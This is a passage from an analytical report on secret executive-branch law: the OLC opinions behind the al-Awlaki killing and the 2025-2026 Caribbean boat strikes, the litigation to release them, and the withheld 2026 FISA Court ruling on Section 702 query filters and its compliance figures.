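Barron also concluded that the Constitution allowed the killing if senior officials had found that capture was not feasible and that al-Awlaki posed a continued and imminent threat. No judge would review those findings. Like Bybee in the interrogation memos, Barron took his facts from the intelligence agencies.

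Al-Awlaki's father asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son. A judge dismissed the suit in December 2010, ruling that the father could not sue on his son's behalf and that the courts could not decide such a question. On September 30, 2011, an American drone strike in Yemen killed al-Awlaki and Samir Khan, another US citizen. The government later said it had not specifically targeted Khan.

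### How the al-Awlaki memo came out

Officials then began to explain the law without releasing the opinion. In a speech at Northwestern University in March 2012, Attorney General Eric Holder said that the government could lawfully kill a citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader if he posed an imminent threat, capture was not feasible, and the operation followed the laws of war. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already sued for the legal opinions under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In January 2013 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the government. She acknowledged the "Alice-in-Wonderland nature" of a result that let officials declare a killing lawful and keep their reasons secret.

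A month later NBC News published a 16-page white paper that the Justice Department had given to congressional committees in place of the opinion. It set out Holder's conditions in more detail. Officials could call a threat imminent without "clear evidence that a specific attack" was coming "in the immediate future." A leader who had recently been involved in planning attacks could count as an imminent threat unless there was evidence that he had given it up. The white paper broadened the ordinary meaning of "imminent" about as much as the FISA Court had broadened that of "relevant."

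The leak alone would not have changed the lawsuit, because courts do not treat an unauthorized disclosure as an official one. But the department itself then released the white paper in response to a FOIA request.

On April 21, 2014, the Second Circuit reversed McMahon's ruling in *New York Times v. Department of Justice*. Judge Jon Newman wrote that the legal analysis had lost any protection it once had, because senior officials had discussed it in public and the department had officially disclosed the white paper. The white paper's reasoning closely matched the opinion's, so releasing the opinion's legal sections would add little to what the government had already said. The government warned that agencies would stop asking OLC for advice if courts could publish it. The judges answered that, by that reasoning, the government could never lose its privilege for legal advice. They let the government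 keep the intelligence about al-Awlaki secret.

The judges held only that this administration had given up the secrecy of its legal reasoning by explaining it publicly. They did not hold that the public has a right to read the law behind a killing, so a later administration could keep its reasoning secret by disclosing less.

President Obama's nomination of Barron to a federal appeals court also helped the requesters, because some senators wanted the opinion released before they voted. In May the administration decided not to appeal, and two days later the Senate confirmed Barron, 53 to 45. The Second Circuit published the redacted opinion on June 23, 2014, almost three years after al-Awlaki's death.

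### The boat strikes and the date of the second memo

In September 2025 the military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs (Engelmayer, 2026, *Opinion & Order*). Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, is hearing the ACLU's lawsuit over the OLC memo behind the strikes.

On July 25, 2025, President Trump directed the Defense Department to use military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "execute order" for lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The military carried out the first strike on September 2, and OLC issued its memo on September 5.

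The written opinion therefore came three days after the first deaths and after the most criticized part of the campaign. According to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, US forces fired again on September 2, 41 minutes after the first missile, at two survivors clinging to the wreckage, killing both.

Some press reports give an earlier date. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, dated the opinion to July 2025 in its coverage of a June 2026 hearing in the case. The court's date is better evidence of when the opinion was signed, but both dates could be right. OLC may have drafted the opinion, or given the same advice orally, before the first strike, as it did with the CIA's interrogation techniques. In the autumn of 2025, Just Security noted that nobody outside the government could tell whether the written approval came before the first strike. The timing matters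 to the people who carried out that strike because they can use reliance on legal advice as a defense only if they had the advice when they acted.

The military later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. By September 30, 2026, 70 strikes had killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*. The Drug Policy Alliance, an advocacy group, put the toll at 244 or more by late November. The administration describes the dead as "narcoterrorists." Relatives and local officials say some were fishermen or laborers. More than a dozen Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike in March 2026 have sued the government.

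### What the intelligence agencies do

The CIA was one of the two agencies that Barron cleared to kill al-Awlaki. In the boat campaign, the Defense Department carries out the strikes, and the intelligence agencies' known role is to help choose targets. Hegseth told Fox News that it took "a couple of weeks, almost a month" to build the intelligence for the first strike, which would fit the four weeks between his order and the attack. The Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2025 that the CIA supplied most of the intelligence for the strikes. The government has not confirmed this.

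Public descriptions of this intelligence have become less specific. Common Dreams' *Trump Condemned for 200+ Extrajudicial Killings After Yearlong Murder Spree at Sea* relays a comparison of announcements by US Southern Command, which runs the operation. In the first two months, the command linked three strikes to named groups, such as the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Most later announcements mentioned only "designated terrorist organizations," and two in August 2026 cited only "confirmed intelligence" that the boat was involved in trafficking. Without access to the evidence or the legal standard, outsiders cannot judge whether any particular boat met that standard.

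### What readers of the memo say it argues

Everything public about the contents of the boat-strike memo is second-hand, from members of Congress who have read it and reporters' unnamed sources. Reports of its length differ. Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes*, which relays a New York Times report, gives about 40 pages. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off* reports that a bar complaint against T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, cites court filings as evidence that the memo is 49 pages long and that he signed it.

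According to most accounts, OLC's central claim is that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. In a war, a soldier who kills an enemy fighter does not commit murder. If those accounts are right, Gaiser, like Barron, treats a killing as lawful because the laws of war permit it. Barron could cite an act of Congress, and the Supreme Court had already treated the fight against al-Qaeda as an armed conflict, but no statute authorizes force against drug cartels. According to Raw Story, OLC relied heavily on Trump's own statements to establish that the conflict exists.

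Many specialists in the laws of war reject the claim. Just Security's backgrounder argues that stopping drug shipments has been police work since the Reagan administration and that calling criminals enemies does not create a war. On the other side, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* quotes Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer. In response to the objection that traffickers are not trying to kill anyone, he said they do intend harm because they want to create addicts. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that OLC's opinion refers to the idea of treating drugs as chemical weapons. Dunlap's point may show that trafficking is vicious, but selling a harmful product is not the sustained fighting between organized forces that an armed conflict normally requires.

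According to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025), OLC's theory is that the military is attacking the drugs, not the people on board. Under the laws of war, an army may destroy a military target even if it expects some civilians to die, provided the deaths are not excessive. If the drugs are the target, commanders need not show that each person on board was an enemy fighter, which would match an order that reportedly did not require them to identify anyone. The theory less clearly covers a second missile fired at men in the water, unless the aim was to destroy cargo left in the wreck.

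Trump has described the purpose differently, telling reporters that "we're just going to kill people that are bringing drugs into our country," according to Just Security.

Several accounts also say that OLC promised legal protection to the people who order and carry out the strikes. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains that military personnel have a duty to obey orders, but not patently illegal ones, such as an order to murder a civilian. An OLC opinion spares an officer from having to decide which kind of order they have been given, and it protects them later, as the interrogation memos protected CIA officers. Such a promise would go further than Barron's opinion, which offered protection only as a consequence of its legal conclusions. The promise's exact wording matters, but nobody outside the government can check it.

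A related position is better documented. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. Truthout reported that in the autumn of 2025, as that deadline passed, Gaiser told a small group of members of Congress that it did not apply because the strikes did not put US troops in danger. Under the reported theory, the campaign counts as a war, which makes the killings lawful, but is too one-sided to require congressional approval. Obama's lawyers had made a similar argument about the bombing of Libya in 2011. The new element was combining this narrow meaning of "hostilities" with a war that the president had declared on his own authority.

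### What officials said while withholding the text

Obama's officials mostly explained their legal reasoning without releasing the opinion behind it, while Trump's officials have mostly just cited their opinion.

In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi declined to confirm to senators that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had written an opinion on the boat strikes, but Charles Young, a Pentagon lawyer, acknowledged the opinion the same day, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes*. Later that autumn the administration let members of Congress and their staffs read it. One senator who had read it said that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world," according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. On November 24, Democrats on the Senate Armed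 Services Committee asked the administration to declassify and release the opinion promptly, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

At a hearing on April 30, 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was asked about the memo and said that commanders "rigorously follow" its guidance, a phrase Engelmayer later quoted. In July Senator Chris Coons asked Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, why the department would not release even a redacted version, or show the memo to senators like him in a classified setting. Blanche replied that the head of OLC had come to explain it and that the claim that the department had hidden its legal basis was "absolutely not true." The ACLU's letter to the court (2026) recounts this exchange and cites Senator Tim Kaine's account that briefers had presented the memo to Congress as "the legal authorization document"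 for the strikes.

In his answer, Blanche treats an oral briefing for some senators as a substitute for the text. Those senators can learn from a briefing what OLC concluded, but they cannot check its argument line by line without the text, and voters have no way to check it.

The administration can publish legal advice on the use of force when it wants to. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the government released the OLC opinion on the operation almost immediately, as Just Security observed. A defender of keeping the boat memo secret could argue that the Maduro operation was over, while the boat strikes are still going on and publishing the memo might help traffickers avoid them. That is a good reason to black out targeting rules, but a weaker one for withholding an argument about whether the country is at war.

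### ACLU v. Department of Justice

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, which had also represented al-Awlaki's father, requested the memo on October 15, 2025, and sued in December. The government cited the three FOIA exemptions that agencies usually use for legal opinions, saying that the memo was classified, that the National Security Act protected the intelligence sources and methods in it, and that it was privileged advice. The Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the memo as confidential advice to the president that contains classified facts. Ryan Watzel, the lawyer who supervises OLC's responses to FOIA requests, supported withholding it in the sworn *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026).

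Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer and a critic of the strikes, told NOTUS that "the legal doctrine is unfavorable to those seeking transparency." The plaintiffs also could not simply repeat the argument that had won in 2014, because officials had disclosed so little of the reasoning. The ACLU's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) concentrated on the claim that the Defense Department had adopted the memo as its working law, the operative rule that FOIA's protection for advice does not cover.

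The Justice Department (2026) gave the judge two main answers in July. It wrote that OLC does not decide whether to use force and that legal advice is "only one of many inputs into that decision." It added that Caine, Young and Blanche had discussed the memo only because senators asked about it. The first answer had worked in the earlier dispute over OLC's opinion for the FBI. The second seems weak, since a general's statement that his commanders follow a document is still his statement even if he made it in response to a question.

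Engelmayer rejected both on September 30, 2026, in a 66-page decision. He found that the Defense Department had "treated the Memo as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). He wrote that other parts of the administration, including the White House, had presented it the same way (quoted in Klasfeld, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*, 2026). He added that the agencies could not claim surprise, given the executive branch's "repeated public statements embracing the OLC memo." The finding meant that the government could no longer claim the privileges for internal deliberations and for a lawyer's advice to a client.

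Engelmayer did not order the memo's release, because the government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential exchanges between a president and his close advisers about a presidential decision. It is the strongest of the three privileges because it can cover a whole document, including the facts in it, and still applies after the president has decided. Engelmayer held that the boat memo qualified for the privilege when OLC wrote it, so the full memo could stay secret even though the military applies it as law.

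But the privilege covers only a small circle around the president, and the government can lose it by sharing a document more widely for purposes other than advising him. The plaintiffs had evidence that people in the Pentagon and the military had read the memo. The Justice Department (2026) told the court that only four physical copies existed and that the Defense Department held one. Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, swore that only a limited number of senior leaders and their lawyers, all with a "need to know," had read that copy.

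The judge wrote that this answer raised more questions than it settled. He said a commander may have to know how far his legal authority extends, but that this "does not make him a presidential adviser" (ABC News, *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes*, 2026). He also accepted that commanders could follow the memo's guidance without having seen it, if they had received its conclusions in another form. He ordered the government to give him, by October 14, the memo and a sworn list of everyone who had ever had access to it, with dates and purposes.

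Under this test, an opinion that commanders have read may lose the presidential privilege, while one they know only through a summary can keep it. The government therefore has a better chance of keeping a binding rule secret if it hides the text from the people who must apply it. Those people are also the most likely to notice factual errors in the memo, as NSA staff might have done with Yoo's.

The government handed over the memo but not the list of its readers. On October 8 it asked Engelmayer to reconsider, arguing that sharing a document inside the executive branch never forfeits the presidential privilege, and that having to tell a judge who had read the memo would violate the separation of powers. Presidents have a real interest in keeping judges from tracking whom they consult, but Engelmayer had said that he alone would see the list if the government wished. On October 27 he refused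 to reconsider, calling each argument "baseless." He said that if the memo had as few readers as the government claimed, his order had offered the government "a straightforward path to victory."

On November 10 the government filed a second declaration from Watzel and a new brief on the privilege. The judge issued an order about the declaration a week later, and the government replied the next day. In early December the judge was still weighing the privilege claim, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

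By then the administration was using the same privilege elsewhere, invoking it in November to withhold a memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. In August the Office of Legal Counsel had advised the White House that executive privilege can cover a president's exchanges with people who do not work for the government. The published opinion, *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), makes confidentiality one of the conditions, and the boat case depends on how many people can read a document before it loses that confidentiality.

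If Engelmayer rejects the presidential privilege, he still has to consider the government's claims about classified information and intelligence sources. Those claims could justify redactions like the ones in the al-Awlaki opinion, which removed most of the evidence but left most of the legal argument readable. If he accepts the privilege, the plaintiffs can appeal to the Second Circuit, the court that released Barron's opinion.

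## Section 702 and the surveillance ruling withheld in 2026

Congress passed Section 702 after the fight over Bush's wiretapping. Its text is public, and since 2015 the government has had to publish the FISA Court's significant rulings on it, but some of the rules for using it have stayed secret. In a March 2026 ruling, a judge of that court objected to how intelligence agencies were pulling Americans' messages out of the collected data. The legal deadline for publishing the ruling passed in September, and the government was still withholding it in early December.

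### Collection and queries

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the FISA Court. Each certification describes a category of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism, and comes with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. If the court approves, the agencies choose the individual targets themselves. They give an American phone or internet company a number or address that the target uses, and the company must hand over the target's communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

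If a target in Istanbul emails a cousin in Detroit, the cousin's replies also go into the government's database, although the government could not have targeted her under Section 702. An agent can then query the database for her name or address and read what she wrote. To get the same emails from her provider in a criminal case, the agent would need a warrant.

The government's position, under presidents of both parties, is that it collected the messages lawfully and needs no new permission to look at them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agrees that no warrant is necessary. Its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) relied on the foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement and assessed whether the program was reasonable as a whole instead of testing each query. Other judges have assessed queries individually. In 2019 the Second Circuit held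 in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that a query is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. On remand, a Brooklyn judge ruled that the FBI's warrantless queries about one US resident had violated the amendment, but she did not suppress the evidence.

The FBI used to run these queries on a huge scale, often without good reason. The FISA Court counted more than 278,000 improper ones in an April 2022 opinion. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), agents searched without a proper basis for the messages of people including protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

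### What the 2024 law requires

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The House came close to requiring a warrant for queries about Americans, but the amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Instead Congress wrote the FBI's internal rules into the statute, most of which the bureau had already adopted. An agent who wants to search for an American's communications now has to go through these steps:

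1. The agent records the reason for the query, which must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.
2. A supervisor or an FBI attorney approves it in advance.
3. The FBI keeps a record of the search term and marks it as belonging to an American.
4. The Justice Department audits the query within 180 days.

The act also bars queries meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat of death or serious injury or to meet the government's duties in litigation. The FISA Court decided in September 2024 that the statute applied this ban only to data collected under certifications from 2024 onward. The court still approved the revised procedures because, according to ODNI's summary of the ruling, they met the requirements for both older and newer certifications. It noted that the procedures would sometimes apply the ban where the statute did not.

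The FBI's deputy director must approve queries about politicians, journalists and political activists. In a letter to other members of Congress, Wyden (2026) wrote that such searches had more than tripled in the previous year and that the FBI refused to explain why. He added that the Justice Department's inspector general had asked the bureau to track every request to the deputy director, including those he denied, and that the FBI had said this would require more resources. The safeguard depends on the judgment of one political appointee, and without a record of denials nobody can tell whether he rejects any requests.

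The law's defenders point to the drop in the FBI's reported queries about Americans, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), but it was still a small fraction of the 2022 total. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counted 56 reforms in the act and wrote that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since.

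The 2024 act also made information about international drug trafficking a kind of foreign intelligence, and the government interpreted that clause more broadly than the FISA Court at first knew. In September 2024, the court approved procedures that covered this information. In March 2025, the judge wrote that the criteria for choosing targets were "now known to be broader than had been apparent" from the government's filings. Officials redacted the kind of information at issue before publishing the opinion. The judge approved the 2025 certifications because their targets still had to be connected to subjects such as terrorism or foreign governments. But in February 2025, the court had found the procedures for a separate drug certification unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, partly because they could reach minor figures in the drug trade and so collect many more irrelevant messages from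 Americans.

### Who has to hand over data

Under Section 702, the government can order only an "electronic communication service provider" to help with surveillance. The 2008 definition covered phone companies, email and online storage services, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage. In 2022 the FISA Court ruled that a company that had resisted an order did not fit the definition, and in 2023 the FISA Court of Review agreed. The government published both rulings but blacked out the company's name and the service it offered. The New York Times later reported that the dispute was about a data center.

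The case went better than the phone records program had. A company objected, and judges heard an argument against the government and rejected its interpretation of a public statute before it became settled practice. The government then asked Congress to change the statute's wording.

Congress did so in the 2024 act by dropping "communication" from "communication service provider" and adding companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Read literally, this covers a very large number of businesses, since almost every office has a router and somebody who maintains it. Congress evidently recognized this breadth, and it exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities such as libraries. Supporters said the change closed a narrow gap created by changes in technology, and that naming the type of company would tell foreign targets which services to avoid.

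According to Wyden, the Biden administration promised to use the new definition only in "a narrow, secret set of circumstances." A secret promise is thus supposed to narrow a broad published statute, whereas in the phone records case a secret interpretation broadened a statute that looked narrow. A business owner who reads the definition learns the most the government could demand, but not what it intends to demand. Wyden opposes the provision even within the secret limits, and argues that they do not bind the Trump administration. He is right about that, whether or not one accepts his warning that the government could conscript cable repairmen as spies, because nothing in the statute would stop officials from going beyond the limits.

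He also wrote that in public testimony in March 2026, the NSA declined to claim that the provision had produced any intelligence value. The agency may have barely used the provision, or it may only have been unwilling to discuss the subject in public.

Companies' willingness to go to court matters more under the new definition. The people whose messages the government collects do not find out, so the law relies partly on companies to object for them. Wyden doubts that large technology firms that want the administration's favor will object. Smaller businesses newly within the definition may be even less likely to hire lawyers for a secret case.

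### The interpretation Wyden says he cannot describe

In March 2026 Wyden told the Senate about "another example of secret law related to Section 702" (quoted in Schneier (2026), *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*). He said that he had asked several administrations to declassify the matter, that all had refused so far, and that he was waiting for an answer from Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. He predicted that when the government declassified it, Americans would be stunned that it had taken so long.

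He wrote in his April letter that multiple administrations have relied on the interpretation and that it "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans." He deposited a classified letter about it with the House security office, where members and cleared staff could read it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also covered the matter in a classified annex to its 2023 report on Section 702.

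The public does not know whether the interpretation came from a court, the Office of Legal Counsel or an agency's own lawyers, or whether it concerns collecting, searching or sharing messages. It is probably not the one at issue in the filter dispute, because Wyden called it separate from the March ruling and asked for both to be declassified.

His record is a reason to take the claim seriously. In 2011 he gave a similar warning about Section 215, and the Snowden documents confirmed it two years later. But a senator who wants to change the law has a reason to describe the secret as shocking, and outsiders cannot judge from his record how much the secret matters.

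### When a filter becomes a query

The third dispute began with a feature of the agencies' search software that narrows a list of results. The statute defines a query, roughly, as the use of a search term to retrieve stored communications of or about Americans. The 2024 requirements apply only to queries about Americans, so agencies had to decide whether narrowing results counts as a query.

Suppose an FBI agent is investigating a foreign arms dealer whose emails the NSA collects. The agent searches for the dealer's email address. Because the dealer is a foreigner abroad, the software logs a query about a non-American, and the agent needs no supervisor's approval. The search returns 3,000 messages between the dealer and 80 other people. The agent then opens a menu of everyone who appears in those messages and selects a professor in Ohio. The screen now shows only the 40 messages between the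 dealer and the professor.

The agent has picked out an American professor by name and is reading her correspondence, but the log contains only one query about a foreigner. Nobody recorded why the professor was of interest, no supervisor approved the search, and it was not added to the annual count of queries about Americans. Auditors who review the queries marked as American will not find it. If the agent had typed the professor's address into the search box instead, every step of the 2024 law would have applied.

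One could reasonably argue that the agent did nothing wrong. The first search was lawful, and the agent could have read all 3,000 messages, including the professor's 40. The filter retrieved no new messages, and it kept the agent from reading those of 79 other people. Searching the database for the professor's address, by contrast, would also have found her messages with every other target.

However, the 2024 law requires an agent to justify an interest in a particular American before looking for that person's messages, and the agent here singled one out with no justification on record. The argument for filters also depends on the first search returning a manageable number of results. Nobody reads hundreds of thousands of messages to find one person's, so filtering a large enough set of results has the same effect as a query for that person.

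The FBI had a tool of this kind, called the Advanced Filter Function, which Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) describes based on the court's 2025 opinion. Users could pick an FBI case file or a communications account from a menu or search bar and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department's overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after the new law took effect. They found that choosing one of those people made the software search the raw data again rather than just sort earlier results. By that finding, the FBI was running queries even under the narrow definition. The government lacked the records to determine whether the queries had followed the rules, and the FBI switched the tool off early in 2025.

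The New York Times reported that the court went further in 2026, with the judge treating the narrowing of a foreign target's messages to those with one American as in itself a query about that American. Under this reading, it would not matter whether the software went back to the raw data.

The Brennan Center's summary of the press reports adds that the FBI had been using a second filtering tool, "this time, seemingly with DOJ's blessing," and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. If the Justice Department did approve the second tool, its lawyers had decided that this kind of filtering was not a query about an American, and analysts at several agencies worked under that rule. Such a decision fits the definition of secret law better than a software fault does. The approval is unconfirmed, however, because no published document shows who approved the tool or why.

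### The ruling of March 17, 2026

The court ruled on March 17, 2026, approving the program for another year but objecting to the filters. The public learned of both on April 9 from the New York Times. According to The American Prospect (2026), the press was the only reason outsiders knew that collection could continue until March 2027 whatever Congress did.

Public knowledge of the ruling comes from three kinds of sources. The mildest account is in unclassified government talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained. According to these, the court found that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies," and the administration had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problems. According to press reports that rely on unnamed people, the agencies had to rebuild the filters. Nextgov/FCW had its own source for the judge's concern about filters but could not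 confirm the Times's details. Wyden, who has read the ruling, wrote on April 13 that the court had found "major compliance problems" directly related to Americans' constitutional rights, and that the administration had not fixed them.

The accounts agree that the problem was serious enough for the court to demand a change, but not on how serious it was. The talking points are consistent with either a search tool that needs a redesign or an agency that has been evading a statute. The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. No outcome is public, so outsiders do not know whether the judge's reading of "query" is still the law or whether analysts are still using the filters.

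Congress was due to decide that spring whether to renew Section 702. At the end of April, Sen. Ron Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension, longer than he wanted, in return for a promise about the ruling (The Intercept, 2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General that they "expect" the government to finish its review and release the opinion within 15 days, so that it could inform the debate. Wyden's office reproduced the letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The 15 days ended on May 15, and the government released nothing.

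The request had no legal force, but the law does give the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General 180 days to declassify such an opinion or publish an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. In July, Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that he expected the release "in advance of the statutory deadline." The deadline was September 13. Eleven days later, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had missed that date too.

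On October 26 Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and to Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence. They demanded the opinion by November 6, along with a written explanation naming the officials responsible for the delay. They argued that if an administration ignores a simple instruction to publish, Congress has no reason to trust it to follow the other limits in Section 702. The White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not respond when WIRED asked about the letter.

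EPIC had requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October, and sued ODNI on November 24 for failing to respond. Congress ordered the release of this opinion, or at least a summary, by a date that has now passed, whereas no statute set a date for publishing the boat memo that the ACLU sued over. The government can still ask the judge to let it withhold classified passages, and such lawsuits usually take longer than the fight over renewal is likely to last.

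As of December 4, 2026, 82 days after the deadline, the government had still not published the opinion.

### The government's reasons

The Justice Department gave Congress the full classified opinion in April, and members could read it. Wyden also described its findings to colleagues in classified letters. So the administration could say that the people voting on the law had the information they needed. The same was largely true of the briefing papers on phone records in 2010 and 2011, and the limits on reading and discussing those papers also apply to the opinion. Voters could not take the ruling into account when they elected a new Congress on November 3.

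Declassifying an opinion also takes a long time. ODNI (2025) says it consulted the Justice Department, FBI, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center about each redaction in the court's March 2025 opinion, because details of targets and techniques would help adversaries avoid detection. That review took 178 of the 180 days allowed. An opinion about how analysts search the data may well contain more of these details than most.

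The 2025 release is also the best evidence against this excuse. Officials finished on time and published enough for outsiders to understand the problem, even though the opinion described the FBI's filter. ODNI said then that specific sensitive facts had to stay secret but the court's legal analysis was unclassified. If the same approach applies to the 2026 ruling, the government could publish the judge's definition of a query and redact details of how the tools work. The statute also allows a summary, which would take less time than a line-by-line review.

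An appeal could explain why officials wanted to wait, since the Court of Review might overturn the ruling. But if the judge's reading is unsettled, members of Congress have more reason to want it public while they decide what the statute should say.

### What the 99 percent figure leaves out

The administration's main answer to critics is that the FBI now almost always follows the rules. FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing in 2026 that the bureau's queries were "over 99 percent compliant," and said the figure came from the FISA Court itself. His remarks appear in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which reprints a Just Security article by Jake Laperruque. An official fact sheet dated March 25, eight days after the ruling, gave a rate of 98.9 percent. WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month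 mentioned the court's objections.

The court's 2025 opinion does contain a number like Patel's. By March 14, 2025, the Justice Department had reported to the court on audits of 4,732 FBI queries about Americans under the 2024 law, of which 31, or 0.66 percent, failed the standard for running a query. In wider reviews summarized in the court's earlier opinions, the failure rate was 1.8 percent in April 2023, 4.2 percent in April 2024 and 1.1 percent in September 2024. The judge wrote that the FBI "seems to be improving." The FBI appears to have made progress on the searches it records, but the progress was uneven, and in one field division 46 of 396 queries failed.

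According to the opinion, the audits cover only queries "identified by the persons conducting them" as being about Americans or presumed Americans. A query is left out of the sample if the agent marks it wrongly or uses software that does not record it as a query. The government does check for wrongly marked queries. Its December 2024 report listed 2,275 queries about Americans, along with 56 that agency staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. The judge concluded that the FBI still had to improve the accuracy of its records. But the government's checks for wrongly marked queries cannot find searches that the software never logged as queries.

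Suppose, for example, that agents log 1,000 queries about Americans in a year and auditors fault 10 of them. The FBI reports 99 percent compliance. Suppose agents also used a filter to single out Americans another 1,000 times, without recording a reason or getting approval. The reported rate is still 99 percent, because auditors did not see those searches. If they were counted, the rate would be 49.5 percent, or 990 of 2,000 searches.

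The actual number of filter searches could be far smaller or far larger than in this example. The Brennan Center calls the true count for 2024 "likely unknowable" because the FBI did not keep it. Many of the searches may have been justified. The 99 percent figure measures whether queries were likely to turn up foreign intelligence, and a search can pass that test even if the agent skipped the paperwork, but auditors then have little to judge it by.

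The missing records also weaken Himes's point that nobody has found intentional abuse since 2024. Reviewers found the earlier abuses by reading the FBI's logs of the searches. An agent who used a filter to look up a former spouse or a political opponent would have left much less for a reviewer to find.

The inspector general's review of October 2025 put compliance at 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025, but found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff and that the bureau was folding it into another division. The inspector general would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past." Outsiders also lack recent public versions of the regular reports that could help them check compliance. In April 2026, the privacy board's staff found that four consecutive semiannual compliance reports had gone to Congress without a declassified version, according to a Prospect report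 relayed by the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

### The lapse of the statute

On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029. Its bill would have required ODNI to review every FBI search for an American each month and made knowing violations of the search rules a crime, but it would not have required a warrant. The monthly reviews would have had the same gap as the audits unless agencies also had to log their filter searches. The ruling that would have explained this gap was not public when the House voted. On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill.

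A dispute over the acting Director of National Intelligence decided the final vote. Gabbard had resigned as director in May, and Trump gave the job on an acting basis to Bill Pulte, a housing regulator. House Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte held the post. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension, 198 to 218, and the statute lapsed the next day. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step, says nineteen Republicans also voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. Two days later Trump wrote that he opposed renewal unless Congress attached his elections bill to it.

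Collection continued because the law lets a certification run to its end even after the statute expires. The March ruling approved a year of surveillance, until March 17, 2027. Since June, that approval has been the program's immediate legal basis, and nobody outside the government can read the opinion that granted it. EPIC calls the ruling "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive," which is slightly overstated because the program also depends on the public provision that keeps old certifications in force.

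Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but he was concerned that companies might stop cooperating. Two had privately warned in 2024 that they would do so if the law expired, even with a certification in place. He, Blanche and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, wrote to congressional leaders that delay would put the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad at risk. The government also says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. Those are strong reasons to keep the collection, which few of the law's critics in Congress want to end, but they have much less bearing on whether an agent should need a judge's approval to search the collected communications for information about an American.

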